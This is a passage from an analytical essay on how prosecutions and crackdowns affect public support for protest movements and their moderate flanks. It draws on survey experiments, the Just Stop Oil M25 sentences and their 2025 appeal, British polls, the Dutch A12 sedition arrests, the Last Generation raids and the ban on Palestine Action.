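The two sets of results disagree about political charges, which reduced support in the experiment but preceded a rise in support on Weibo. Participants in the experiment had never heard of the critic, whereas people who post about an arrested critic may already be followers. The authorities also chose which charges to bring, and tended to bring non-political ones against critics with larger followings. Censorship and the closure of the critics' own accounts may have changed who was posting. The experiment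 is therefore better evidence of a charge's effect, while the Weibo data show that something similar may happen outside a survey.

Protesters in democracies more often face charges for the protest itself. Even the blackmail convictions of SHAC's leaders would not count as non-political under Pan and colleagues' definition, because the blackmail was part of the campaign. Still, prosecutors can often choose between offences for the same conduct, and "conspiracy" sounds worse than "obstruction". An experiment could hold the act and the sentence constant and vary only the name of the offence.

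The public's judgement depends on how the protest is described as well as on the charge. Edwards and Arnon (2021), in *Violence on Many Sides*, used survey experiments, including in Israel, to distinguish three things that a government or newspaper can emphasise: whether protesters threaten harm, whether they carry weapons and who they are. Whether people saw a protest as violent depended on how the researchers described the participants and their actions. Sprengholz and Meier cite this research for the finding that people accept repression more readily when they fear that a movement will harm them.

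This matters for moderates because violent and peaceful people often attend the same protest. Edwards and Arnon, in *More Than Reporting*, warn that coverage of the violent part of a largely peaceful protest could undermine public support for the whole movement. If so, a trial that puts a few bottle-throwers back in the news may also change how the public remembers the other protesters.

### Liking the protesters and liking their cause

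The experiments suggest that whether people see a punishment as unjust depends heavily on what they already think of those punished. The Russian experiments are the strongest evidence because they compared similar treatment of different people. The German results are consistent with this, since support for the Last Generation was low and few participants objected to its punishment.

People can share a group's aims without liking the group. People who wanted more climate policy gave the Last Generation much more money than people who wanted less, but most of those who noticed the state's strictness did not call it inappropriate. A radical group therefore can't count on everyone who shares its goal to object when its members go to prison, because its radical tactics make it disliked.

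People's judgments of a punishment depend on more than whether they already liked the protesters. Some punishments are severe enough to shock even people who dislike the victims, and about a fifth of Russians who strongly disliked the protesters disapproved of the violence. New opinions may also be easier to change than established ones. The critic in Pan and colleagues' study was a stranger to the participants, and the charge made a clear difference. The Last Generation had been in the news for well over a year when Sprengholz and Meier ran their survey, and reading a few paragraphs did little to change opinions of it.

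### From Russia and China to democracies

Three of these experiments took place in countries where criticising the government can be dangerous, so some participants may have said they approved of repression out of fear. This problem seems to have been limited. Many of the Russian participants openly disapproved of the crackdown and of Putin, and reminding Chinese participants that their answers were anonymous made no significant difference. But neither check can rule out that some people hid their views.

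High trust in the courts is a bigger obstacle to applying the Chinese results elsewhere. Pan and colleagues found that 89% of participants leaned towards believing the critic guilty, and they cite a 2018 survey in which 85% of Chinese respondents considered the judicial system trustworthy. They expect non-political charges to work less well in a polarised country, where the ruling party's supporters may think a charge against an opponent is justified and the opponent's supporters may suspect a plot.

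The punishments also differed. The Russians read about mass arrests and serious injuries, while a climate activist in Britain or Germany is more likely to face a judge. People who trust the judge should find a prison sentence easier to accept than a beating, so a Western court may provoke less disapproval than the Russian figures suggest. But Russians are more used to police violence, which may have made them harder to shock. Because these differences would affect disapproval in opposite ways, the percentages are a poor guide to British or German opinion.

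The underlying tendency seems to exist in democracies too. Naunov cites earlier experiments by Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts, who found that people in the United States and Israel were more willing to support a crackdown on protesters from ethnic minorities, partly because they saw those protesters as more violent. These experiments were about ethnicity, and people may feel differently about activists they dislike for blocking their way to work. Still, they suggest that the Russian results are not peculiar to Putin's Russia.

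### What a short text leaves out

What readers already remember can limit the effect of an invented news story. Joly and colleagues found that 23% of the people who had read about the demonstration in the park later said that the activists had blocked a street. These readers had apparently seen so much coverage of road-blocking that they added it to a story that did not mention it. If one story can't correct such a memory, its failure to change opinions doesn't show that months of coverage would also fail.

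None of these experiments followed participants over time, though a real prosecution can stay in the news from the arrest to the appeal. Repeated coverage might gradually reduce hostility, fix the image of the activists as criminals, or bore people. British polls on sentencing and a British experiment that used 100 news articles come closer to the coverage that people see.

The vignettes also included little personal detail about the prisoners. Sprengholz and Meier's participants learned that a court had jailed "a member of the climate group", with no name, age or family. Real campaigns work hard to make a defendant known, as John Richardson did on his lecture tour. Reactions to a stranger's eight-month sentence are therefore weak evidence of whether people can come to sympathise with a woman jailed for four years when they know about her and her family.

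The participants also did not hear from any campaign against the punishment. Hess and Martin expect institutional repression to backfire only when a movement mobilizes against it, so the weak results do not refute their theory. They do count against the simpler idea that people will be outraged as soon as they learn of a harsh sentence.

Averages can also obscure the few people who would join a movement. If a prison sentence made one German adult in a thousand angry enough to join a climate group, that would be about 70,000 recruits, many times more than most radical groups ever attract. A sample of 1,132 would include about one such person, whose donation would barely change the average. These experiments are therefore much better at measuring public sympathy than at detecting a small but important rise in mobilisation.

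### The untested effect on moderates

None of these experiments varied both a radical flank's behaviour and the state's punishment of it while measuring support for moderates. Simpson and colleagues left out punishment, while Sprengholz and Meier measured support only for the radicals. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Huff and Kruszewska designed an experiment on government responses ranging from arrests to harsher repression, but the outcome was support for the protesting organisation. In *Punishing Protesters on the “Other Side”*, Silver and Shi asked 1,229 Americans how far they supported repressing and punishing protesters, which also concerns the people punished.

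Joly and colleagues came closest, because they measured feelings towards Fridays for Future. Neither the blockade nor the violence changed those feelings. But drivers, rather than the state, attacked the activists. No version of the experiment had drivers attack the peaceful demonstration, so it can't show whether the violence would have had a different effect if the activists had not blocked the road. Most Germans knew Fridays for Future well by 2023, which may also have made opinions of it hard to shift.

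A better experiment would use four groups of participants. Two would read about a flank that used radical tactics, and two about a flank that used peaceful tactics. Within each pair, one group would also learn that a court had imprisoned the flank's members. Everyone would then rate the same moderate organisation. This would show whether sympathy for the prisoners helps the moderates or reduces the benefit they get from being contrasted with the radical flank.

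The main difficulty is sample size. The gain for moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments was only about a seventh of a standard deviation. By the usual planning rules, an experiment would need roughly 6,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that prison had wiped out a gain of that size, and about four times as many to detect that prison had halved it. All the experiments described here were smaller than that, so most would probably have missed a change even if they had asked about moderates in the right way.

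Researchers would also need to test how moderates react, since the public may judge a moderate organisation by whether it condemns the sentence, welcomes it or keeps quiet. They could vary this reaction in the same experiment, but would need a still larger sample.

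## Long sentences for British climate activists

In 2023 and 2024 British courts gave members of Just Stop Oil some of the longest prison terms that nonviolent protesters in the country have ever received. The press reported terms of up to five years, and pollsters asked the public about them directly. Participants in the German experiment, by comparison, read a few paragraphs about an eight-month sentence.

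### The new protest offences

Until 28 June 2022, prosecutors in England and Wales could charge people who blocked a major road with the common law offence of public nuisance, which had no statutory maximum sentence. Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act then replaced it with a statutory offence that carries up to ten years in prison. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others* (2025), the main ruling on Just Stop Oil's sentences, Parliament made this change as non-violent lawbreaking by groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain was increasing.

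The new offence is narrower than the old one in that prosecutors must show the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. But the obstruction doesn't have to be serious. Anyone who obstructs the public in exercising a shared right can be guilty, unless they have a reasonable excuse.

The Public Order Act followed in 2023. Novara Media's *People Want Action on Climate Change* lists the measures the government proposed in the bill: bans on activists locking themselves to buildings or obstructing transport works, preventive court orders against activists, and wider stop and search powers. YouGov found majority support for each measure, from 51% for stop and search to 66% for the ban on obstructing transport works. The longest sentences did not rely on the act, since they were for protests in November 2022.

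### Five years for planning a blockade

Morgan Trowland and Marcus Decker received the first long prison sentences after climbing a bridge on the M25, the motorway around London, in October 2022. In April 2023 a judge sentenced Trowland to three years and Decker to two years and seven months. The Court of Appeal called these sentences severe but upheld them.

Three weeks after the bridge protest, Just Stop Oil supporters began climbing the gantries, the metal frames that carry signs above the motorway. Police arrested 45 people over four days. The protests delayed 708,523 vehicles by a total of 50,856 hours. The average delay was only about four minutes per vehicle, but some people missed funerals. The estimated economic cost was £769,966, and the protests cost London's Metropolitan Police more than £1 million.

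Prosecutors charged five organisers with conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. Much of the evidence came from a Zoom call held five days before the protests began. A journalist from the *Sun* exposed the plans discussed on the call (Byline Times, 2024). Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Just Stop Oil, said on the call that climbers spaced evenly around the M25 could stop traffic on the motorway and the roads leading to it.

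A jury convicted all five on 11 July 2024. A week later Judge Hehir sentenced Hallam to five years and Daniel Shaw, Louise Lancaster, Lucia Whittaker de Abreu and Cressida Gethin to four years each. Big Issue's *Hefty jail terms for Just Stop Oil activists* reported that these were believed to be the harshest sentences ever given to peaceful protesters.

The judge considered both the disruption the five caused and the gridlock they had hoped for, as the law required. He also pointed to the risk of accidents. All five had convictions for earlier protests, were on bail when they committed the offence, and knew they were breaching a High Court injunction. He accepted that there was a consensus that climate change was real and required action, but said the planned disruption was too extreme for leniency.

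Hehir explicitly intended the sentences as a deterrent. He saw a real risk that each defendant would commit further serious offences without "exemplary sentences", and he hoped the sentences would also deter others who shared their outlook.

He also thought that four of the five had tried to turn the trial into a protest. He said he would not punish them for it, but told Shaw that it removed any mitigation based on the prospect of rehabilitation.

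### The March 2025 appeal

Sixteen Just Stop Oil activists, including the five organisers, appealed together in January 2025. The others had climbed gantries, occupied tunnels under the roads to an oil terminal in Essex, or thrown soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* at the National Gallery. The environmental groups Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace intervened to support the argument that the judges had wrongly ignored the activists' conscientious motives.

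English courts already recognised conscience as a possible reason for a lighter sentence. In Trowland's case, the Court of Appeal had described this as a kind of bargain. Protesters who show a sense of proportion and avoid excessive damage or inconvenience may receive some leniency, which may encourage them to respect the law. Their claim to leniency weakens as the protest becomes more disproportionate.

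On 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that Hehir was wrong to give the organisers' conscientious motives no weight. Such a motive can make offenders less culpable, and a judge may disregard it only in the most exceptional case. Hehir had also failed to consider, in sentencing, the organisers' rights to free expression and peaceful assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights. Trespassing on the gantries had greatly weakened those rights but had not removed them.

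The court reduced six sentences:

- Hallam's fell from five years to four. It was his first immediate prison sentence, although he had eleven relevant convictions.
- Shaw's and Lancaster's fell from four years to three.
- Whittaker de Abreu's fell from four years to 30 months. She had not disrupted the trial and had not reoffended since November 2022.
- Gethin's also fell from four years to 30 months. She was 20 at the time of the protests, and the court said that being intelligent was not the same as being mature.
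- Gaie Delap, who had climbed a gantry, had her sentence cut from 20 months to 18.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the other ten appeals, according to its *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025). The ten included appeals against Larch Maxey's three-year sentence for the tunnel protest and the soup-throwers' terms of 24 and 20 months. The ruling reduced the combined length of the sixteen sentences from about 41 years to about 35.

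The activists therefore established that conscience matters in sentencing, but gained less from it in practice. A judge can still find a conscientious protester highly culpable, and doesn't have to say how much the motive reduced the sentence. The court also still treated deterrence as a legitimate aim. It observed that earlier, shorter sentences had plainly not deterred these activists, whose own barrister said they had expected to spend at least some time in prison.

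Accounts of the ruling differed sharply. Greenpeace (2025) called it "an important win", while Mathiesen and Mitsopoulou (2025) reported in *UK's Just Stop Oil wins a cut in jail time* that the activists had largely failed. About 20 supporters in court took off their jackets to reveal T-shirts reading "CORRUPTION IN COURT". They were trying to discredit an official channel, as Martin advises, but corruption was hard to argue when the court had just shortened six of the sentences.

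### Sentences since the appeal

Courts have continued to imprison climate activists, though for shorter periods than the M25 organisers received. In May 2025 a court sentenced several people to up to 30 months for planning to disrupt Manchester Airport the previous August. One of them, Ella Ward, received 18 months after spending ten months in jail awaiting sentence, according to Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025).

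In December 2025 Judge Perrins sentenced six more people who had climbed gantries in November 2022. Four received between 20 and 30 months in prison, and two received suspended sentences. Just Stop Oil (2025) reported that the judge accepted that acting on conscience lessened their culpability. But the prison terms were no shorter than those of the gantry climbers sentenced in 2024. Those climbers had pleaded guilty, while these six had gone to trial.

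The most recent case ended more leniently, with an Oxford judge giving two men suspended sentences of 20 and 16 weeks in September 2026. They had sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic university building, in October 2023. Cleaning the building cost £2,984.83. Before the trial, the judge had told both men that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, but that they might otherwise go to prison. One pleaded guilty. A jury convicted the other, but he also received a suspended sentence, as Just Stop Oil (2026) reported.

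The appeal ruling still guides these cases. Ni Chearnaigh (2026), in a June blog post for the London barristers' chambers Garden Court, summarised it as requiring judges to consider conscience when assessing culpability, but to give it less weight the more disproportionate the offence.

*Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists* (Montague, 2026) reports that researchers at Queen Mary University of London and the campaign group Defend Our Juries found 286 cases since 2019 in which climate or Palestine solidarity protesters had gone to prison. The 256 cases they could verify added up to 136 years, an average of a little over six months. The M25 terms were therefore far from typical, even among imprisoned protesters. The average also includes terms of several years, such as those reported in ABC News' *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory*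 (2026).

### Why Just Stop Oil stopped

On 27 March 2025, twenty days after the appeal ruling, Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive campaign. It held its last action on 26 April. It said it had won because the Labour government elected in July 2024 had adopted the group's demand for no new oil and gas licences.

However, the group kept campaigning after it had won. Benjamin Abrams, a sociologist at University College London, told Big Issue after the July 2024 sentencing that the group's initial demands had already been met. The group continued its campaign for another eight months.

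Deterrence does not explain the timing well either. Trowland's three-year sentence in April 2023 did not prevent a wave of protests at sporting and cultural events that July, or the paint attack in Oxford that October. The plan to disrupt Manchester Airport dates from August 2024, weeks after the five-year sentence.

A gradual loss of people could explain the delay better than a sudden loss of nerve. Some of the group's most experienced organisers were in prison, and others spent months in custody awaiting trial. A small group whose tactics usually end in arrest constantly needs new volunteers. A policy victory also gives existing volunteers a respectable reason to stop. Success and repression may both have contributed, but separating their effects would require figures on how many people joined, left or refused to take further risks.

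Abrams had expected the sentences to have the opposite effect. He said committed climate activists had already "priced in" the risk of prison, and that long terms for blocking roads might persuade them to do something more disruptive. The Extinction Rebellion survey gives this some support because activists who had experienced repression were more willing to break rules. But Abrams also predicted renewed and radical disruption in the following months, whereas Just Stop Oil wound down its campaign in less than a year. Some of its members may have carried on elsewhere, since the group said its supporters would help build "what comes next".

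### Polls that disagree

Polls about punishing climate protesters have produced contradictory headlines. The University of Bristol's *New survey reveals British public generally think disruptive, non-violent protesters should not be imprisoned* summarises a survey that YouGov conducted for Bristol researchers in summer 2023. After the July 2024 sentencing, Social Change Lab, a think tank that studies protest movements, asked people about the organisers' prison terms. YouGov asked about the same terms that October, and its article *But what forms of climate protest would the public find acceptable?* reported nearly the opposite result.

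| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bristol and YouGov, 2023 | 2,069 adults in Britain | The most appropriate punishment for "non-violent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road" | 29% prison, 37% a fine, 15% no punishment, 7% arrest with no further penalty |
| Same survey | Same | Just Stop Oil | 68% unfavourable, including 44% very unfavourable |
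| Social Change Lab, 2024, in Big Issue | Not stated | The four- and five-year M25 sentences | 61% too harsh, 27% proportionate, 12% too lenient |
| YouGov, October 2024 | Not stated in the article | The same M25 sentences | 65% about right or not long enough |
| Same survey | Same | The soup-throwers' sentences of 20 months and two years | 37% about right, 36% not harsh enough |

The two 2024 polls can't both be a good estimate of what the public thought of the M25 sentences. At most 35% of people in YouGov's survey thought them too harsh, compared with 61% in Social Change Lab's. Different wording or samples might explain the gap, but neither article gives enough detail to tell. Citing either poll alone as the view of the British public is therefore risky.

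Berglund and colleagues, who commissioned the 2023 survey, believe that people support punishment much more when a question mentions Just Stop Oil. They had deliberately asked about punishment before naming the group. This may partly explain the difference in results, but the questions also differed in other ways. In 2023 people chose a penalty for blocking a road, while in 2024 they judged a sentence that a court had already passed on people who planned four days of blockades. Some may have assumed that the judge had good reasons. The group's name also can't explain why Social Change Lab's poll, which concerned the same activists, found a majority on the other side.

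Earlier polls make YouGov's 2024 result less surprising. In October 2022, YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,700 adults and found that 36% said the policing of demonstrations was not strict enough, 22% said it was about right and 24% said it was too strict. A GB News poll of 1,198 people the following month found that 13% supported Just Stop Oil's disruption and 62% opposed it (Bennett, 2022, *Just THIRTEEN per cent of Brits support Just Stop Oil protests*).

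Many people also support protest in principle but object to disruption. The civil liberties organisation Liberty (2024) found in a survey of 2,079 people that 83% thought everyone should be able to protest about issues they cared about. Byline Times reported that 67% favoured restricting protests that seriously disrupted daily life.

People who are concerned about the environment tend to be more lenient towards disruptive protesters, but many still accept long sentences. In the Bristol survey, 13% of those who ranked the environment among the country's three most important issues chose prison for disruptive protesters, compared with 36% of everyone else. When YouGov asked about the M25 organisers, however, 48% of people who wanted the government to do more about climate change thought the sentences were about right or too short.

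There is good evidence that most people would not choose prison for an ordinary road-blocker, but much weaker evidence on whether most people thought the M25 organisers' sentences were too harsh.

### Support for moderates and for the policy

The M25 sentences caused outrage, but the best-documented reactions came from organisations and people already concerned with protest or the climate. Amnesty International UK called the sentences "draconian". Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, called them disproportionate. Dale Vince, a Labour donor who had once funded Just Stop Oil, asked the attorney general to intervene. None of the polls above surveyed the same people before and after the sentencing, so they can't show whether any sympathy became support for the group, for moderates or for climate policy.

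The best British evidence that radical protest benefits moderates is a 2024 study of the M25 protests themselves, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, by Markus Ostarek and three colleagues. According to an earlier version of the study from Social Change Lab, YouGov surveyed 1,415 people just before the November 2022 protests and again soon afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

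That rise could have come from news of COP27, the UN climate summit held at the same time. But people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to show larger increases in support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it. The researchers interpreted this as a positive radical flank effect. Support for climate policies also rose, but this was not linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The correlation was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

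Unlike the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, this evidence comes from real protests, but it is weaker evidence of causation because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to hear more about Just Stop Oil. Someone who began following the news more closely that week might have learned about the group and warmed to Friends of the Earth for separate reasons. The survey also asked about both organisations together, which may have made the moderate one look better by comparison.

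The second survey ended in November 2022, twenty months before the organisers went to prison, so their sentences cannot have caused the effect. Police had already arrested dozens of climbers, but the study did not separate public reaction to the arrests from reaction to the blockade. If news about a radical group is enough to help moderates, the heavy coverage of the July 2024 sentencing might have helped Friends of the Earth again. It might equally have made Just Stop Oil look less threatening and weakened the contrast between the two groups. Repeating the two surveys around the sentencing would have helped show which happened.

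Berglund and colleagues found that concern about climate change stayed high throughout the campaign. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new oil and gas licences than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it started. Conservative voters accounted for most of the temporary shift, and the researchers think the government's arguments about energy security influenced them more than the protests did.

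Support for Just Stop Oil's main demand was about the same seven months after the M25 sentences as it had been well before them. Polls taken this far apart could miss a short-lived reaction, but they show no sign of a lasting gain.

Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil neither won the public over to its demand nor turned people against it. The group may still have put oil and gas licences on the agenda. Articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Ministers were promoting new licences over the same months, which could also explain the rise. Few people seem to have learned what the group wanted, since only 17 of 250 people in a small online survey could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, but not to Just Stop Oil.

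Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* presents preliminary results from a recent experiment, which found a small gain in support for policy. From every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years, the researchers drew 100 at random, giving those with more readers a higher chance of selection. They then compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

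Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's main problems, up 13% from a baseline of 13%. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from 47%, but the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%. The article does not specify whether these are percentage points or proportional changes. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change, so the study found no gain in participation.

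Many of the articles were about Just Stop Oil, and a good number covered harsh legal measures, so they were closer to the public's real experience than an invented story about a protest with no police or courts. The results suggest that news containing both disruption and punishment can slightly increase support for climate policy. However, the comparison group had read nothing, so the gain could have come from the protests, the punishments or a reminder that the environment mattered.

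The researchers found few detectable differences between types of article, but only 26 people read each one, so modest differences would be hard to detect. They also don't know whether the effect of one article fades or accumulates over months of reading. They asked twelve colleagues to weigh the results. Six leaned towards seeing the policy gain as more important, one towards the loss of environmentalist identity, and five were too uncertain to choose.

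The study did not measure sympathy for prisoners or support for moderate groups. The fall in environmentalist identity could be a bad sign for moderate groups if it means people are distancing themselves from the whole movement. Vandeweerdt offers a milder interpretation, that readers were mainly saying they were unlike the activists in the article.

### Legal risks for moderate protesters

The new laws can apply to people with no connection to Just Stop Oil. Police used the Public Order Act to arrest anti-monarchy protesters at the coronation of King Charles III in 2023, as Big Issue noted.

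Just Stop Oil is not solely to blame for these laws. The government had proposed the 2022 measures before the group began protesting, and a YouGov survey that February found 63% support for provisions against tactics such as road-blocking and slow marches. Berglund and colleagues also describe a global trend towards criminalising protest. They think Just Stop Oil may have been somewhat counterproductive by helping ministers justify tougher laws, but they consider it unfair to blame the people being repressed for the repression.

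Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace had a clear interest in the appeal, because a ruling that trespassing protesters had no right to free expression would have weakened the position of any campaigner who entered private land. In 2023, for example, Greenpeace activists draped black fabric over the Yorkshire home of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. By joining the case, the two organisations could defend protesters' right to free expression without endorsing the M25 blockade.

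The public may not draw this distinction. YouGov's October 2024 survey covered nine forms of climate protest, and only a demonstration in a town square was acceptable to most people. A demonstration outside a senior politician's home was acceptable to 43%, and blocking motorways to 11%. An organisation that considers itself moderate may therefore use methods that most people do not accept. This gives it more to fear from laws against radicals and perhaps more to lose by associating with them. The polls do not show whether supporting the appeal affected either organisation's popularity.

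There is less evidence that the laws have deterred moderates from protesting. Index on Censorship describes growing pressure on environmental activists, but its opening example, Ward, had planned to disrupt an airport and so belongs to the radical flank. In the Extinction Rebellion survey, people who expected climate protesters to face punishment were no less willing overall to attend lawful demonstrations. Moderates do face legal risk, but the size of any chilling effect remains uncertain.

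### The case for the sentences

Defenders of the sentences have a strong argument based on democracy. The organisers wanted to force the government to act, and on the Zoom call Hallam spoke of causing "massive economic disruption" that ministers could not ignore. The Court of Appeal distinguished this from persuasion, and from a march that holds up traffic only as a side effect. In a democracy, people who lose an argument over policy are normally expected to keep arguing and voting. A small group that can close the country's busiest roads until it gets its way takes the choice of policy away from everyone else.

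The same rule has to apply to causes that climate activists oppose. Drivers might block the M25 for four days to demand the repeal of every climate law. A judge who gave Hallam a much lighter sentence than those drivers because the climate mattered more would be taking sides in a political dispute. This is why English judges are not allowed to assess the merits of a protester's cause. They can take account of sincerity, but the drivers might be just as sincere as Hallam.

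Lighter penalties had also failed to stop some of the defendants. In July 2022 Lancaster climbed an M25 gantry in breach of an injunction, and the High Court gave her a suspended prison sentence. She helped to organise the November protests while that sentence was still in force. When someone keeps offending after fines, bail and a suspended sentence, a judge has few options other than prison.

These arguments justify a substantial punishment, but they do not show that the original terms were right. The Court of Appeal accepted most of the arguments and still found the organisers' sentences manifestly excessive. The reduced terms of 30 months to four years are easier to defend. Even those seem long for people who used no violence, though opinions will differ on how much weight to give the 700,000 delayed vehicles and the much worse disruption the organisers had intended.

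If the government wanted to clear the roads without provoking a large backlash, the long sentences may have worked, but this is hard to establish. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests within nine months of the July 2024 sentencing, and the sentences do not seem to have increased public support for its demand. But ministers had also granted the group's main demand by then. The long sentences made the difference only if the protests would otherwise have continued after the policy changed and shorter terms would not have stopped them.

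## Recent crackdowns in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain

The long prison sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists do not seem to have brought many outsiders into the group's campaign. After three other recent crackdowns, on Dutch and German climate activists and on a British pro-Palestinian group, outsiders protested publicly, and some risked arrest. It is harder to tell how much of this protest the crackdowns caused.

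### The A12 sedition arrests

In 2022 the Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion began blocking the A12 motorway in The Hague, close to parliament and several ministries. It wanted the government to end subsidies and tax breaks for fossil fuels, which it estimated at €17.5 billion a year. The first blockades were small. Police arrested 62 people at the October blockade and 150 at the November one.

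The group planned its next blockade for 28 January 2023. On 19 January police arrested one of its spokespeople, Lucas Winnips, on suspicion of sedition, which in Dutch law includes publicly urging people to commit a crime. A week later they arrested six more activists at home. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the total was eight.

The Dutch prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) gave its reasons at a hearing that March, in *Onderzoek Lignol en Quistinic* (2023). During the November blockade, activists had walked across the road in front of cars coming out of a dark underpass, where the speed limit was 70 kilometres an hour. Drivers had to brake to avoid hitting them, and one defendant later admitted that it had been dangerous. The prosecutors stressed that all the suspects had gone home on the day of their arrest, well before the January blockade. They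 also argued that climate activists could not have more freedom to break the law than people with a less popular cause.

Critics thought the state was already treating protesters differently depending on their cause. Farmers had recently blocked dozens of roads with tractors, and the activists' lawyer said police had let some of them carry on for up to two hours. The day after the six arrests, the trade union FNV, Greenpeace Netherlands, the environmental group Milieudefensie and six other organisations said they intended to join the protest (DutchNews.nl, *Protests over climate activists’ arrests on incitement charges*, 2023). Nearly 50 organisations expressed solidarity with the activists (Civicus Monitor, *Six climate activists arrested on suspicion of sedition*, 2023).

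These announcements are the clearest sign of backfire in the Dutch case. They came within days of the arrests, and the organisations said they were defending the right to protest. Established groups moved closer to the radical flank, although the Austrian experiment suggested that moderates gain by distancing themselves from it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this reduced public support for Greenpeace or the FNV.

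The size of the crowd is harder to interpret. On 28 January hundreds of people blocked the road and about 1,000 others gathered above the underpass to support them, according to DutchNews.nl's *Hundreds of climate activists gather in The Hague, block the A12* (2023). Police arrested 768. An Extinction Rebellion spokesperson said the turnout was partly a response to the "criminalization of nonviolent climate activism", Fox News reported.

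But Extinction Rebellion had expected a large crowd before police arrested anyone for sedition. On 13 January a court gave four activists 45 hours of community service each for preparing an earlier blockade. In a statement that day, printed in Boeddhistisch Dagblad's *Rebellen in hoger beroep tegen veroordeling voorbereiden van A12 blokkade*, the group said it expected about 1,000 people on 28 January and that its training sessions were overfull. By then, almost 400 economists had also called for an end to the subsidies.

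If the group's forecast of 1,000 people counted only those on the road, the sedition arrests did not make the blockade larger than expected, though they may have brought more supporters to stand above it. If the forecast included those supporters, turnout exceeded it by several hundred. The number of people arrested grew by about two and a half times between October and November, then fivefold between November and January. Growth sped up, but it was already fast, and arrest figures depend partly on how many people the police decide to detain.

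The later blockades were much bigger. *More than 3,000 Extinction Rebellion climate activists block A12; one arrested* (NL Times, 2023) gives Extinction Rebellion's count of over 3,000 people on 11 March. *Netherlands police detain thousands of climate protesters* (DW, 2023) reports that the mayor's office estimated 10,000 on 9 September, when police arrested about 2,400. Earlier that week, a research centre had put the subsidies at about €37.5 billion, more than double the figure Extinction Rebellion had been using. By September, people had many reasons to join that were unrelated to the sedition arrests in January.

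Taking part also carried little legal risk, and people who came to show solidarity could expect to be home that evening. After the May blockade, police released most of the more than 1,500 people they had arrested, and only 40 faced prosecution, according to International IDEA's *Police arrest over 1500 climate activists for blocking motorway* (2023).

Even the organisers received mild sentences. In August 2023 a court gave seven of the eight 30 or 60 hours of community service, according to Boeddhistisch Dagblad's *Zeven activisten veroordeeld voor opruiing gaan in beroep tegen vonnis rechtbank*. It acquitted the eighth, who had discussed the protests only in private Signal groups. Critics therefore had little reason to object to the length of the sentences. DutchNews.nl's *Right to demonstrate ‘under strain’ after mass arrest of protesters* (2023) reported that the Dutch human rights watchdog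 was especially worried about the dawn raids on people who had called for a protest that had not yet happened. A court later found that the authorities had wrongly banned three of the eight from the area around the A12, because no blockade they had called for had taken place when the bans began.

In October 2023, after almost four weeks of daily blockades, the Dutch lower house asked the government for a plan to phase out the subsidies. Extinction Rebellion suspended the blockades, then resumed them in February 2024 because it thought the government had failed to produce a proper plan. The vote came more than eight months after the sedition arrests, so it is weak evidence of their effect.

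A poll for the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, taken the day before the daily blockades began, found that 80% of people opposed the blockade and 14% supported it, while 70% wanted the subsidies to end. The established organisations had joined a protest that most people opposed, although most agreed with its goal. Without a similar poll from before the arrests, we cannot tell whether either opinion had changed.

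### The raids on the Last Generation

On 24 May 2023 German police searched 15 properties in an investigation of seven people connected with the Last Generation. Munich prosecutors suspected them of forming or supporting a criminal organisation, which section 129 of the German criminal code defines broadly as a group that aims to commit offences carrying a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison. The prosecutors said the suspects had raised at least €1.4 million in donations, mainly to pay for further crimes, and suspected two of them of trying to sabotage an oil pipeline.

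The authorities also took over the Last Generation's website and posted a notice calling the group a criminal organisation and warning that donating to it was a crime. No court had ruled on either claim, and the authorities soon had to take the notice down. While it was up, it gave even people who had donated small sums reason to fear prosecution.

Supporters held solidarity marches in Berlin and other cities, and the group appealed for money. The marches are weaker evidence than the Dutch announcements that outsiders rallied to the group, because the marchers may already have been supporters. A rise in donations after a raid would also be hard to interpret. Regular donors might give earlier than planned, or give again because they think the police have seized their last payment. Detecting new support would require knowing how many people gave for the first time and whether they kept giving.

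There is little sign of a wider shift in public opinion. In the donation experiment six months later, few participants objected to strict treatment of the group. The raids might have made people slightly more sympathetic, but only a survey that had asked the same questions before May could show this.

The investigation continued despite the protests. In November 2023 a Munich court upheld the searches because it found sufficient initial grounds for suspicion. In May 2024 prosecutors in Neuruppin, near Berlin, charged five members with forming a criminal organisation, over actions that included attacks on an oil refinery's installations. Munich prosecutors later brought charges too.

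### The ban on Palestine Action

The British government went further and banned Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation. The group wanted to shut down the British business of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer, and damaged the property of Elbit and of companies it accused of helping Elbit. On 20 June 2025 three of its activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military planes. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, confirmed the same day that she would ban the group. The ban took effect on 5 July.

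The government had other reasons for the ban besides the break-in. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), government experts had unanimously supported a ban in March. They linked the group to three terrorist incidents, all involving serious property damage at defence companies. The group worked through secret cells, and its "Underground Manual" contained advice for members on smashing things with sledgehammers and avoiding detection. The government thought the attacks were becoming more serious and that a ban would disrupt the group's recruitment, funding and operations in ways that ordinary criminal law could not.

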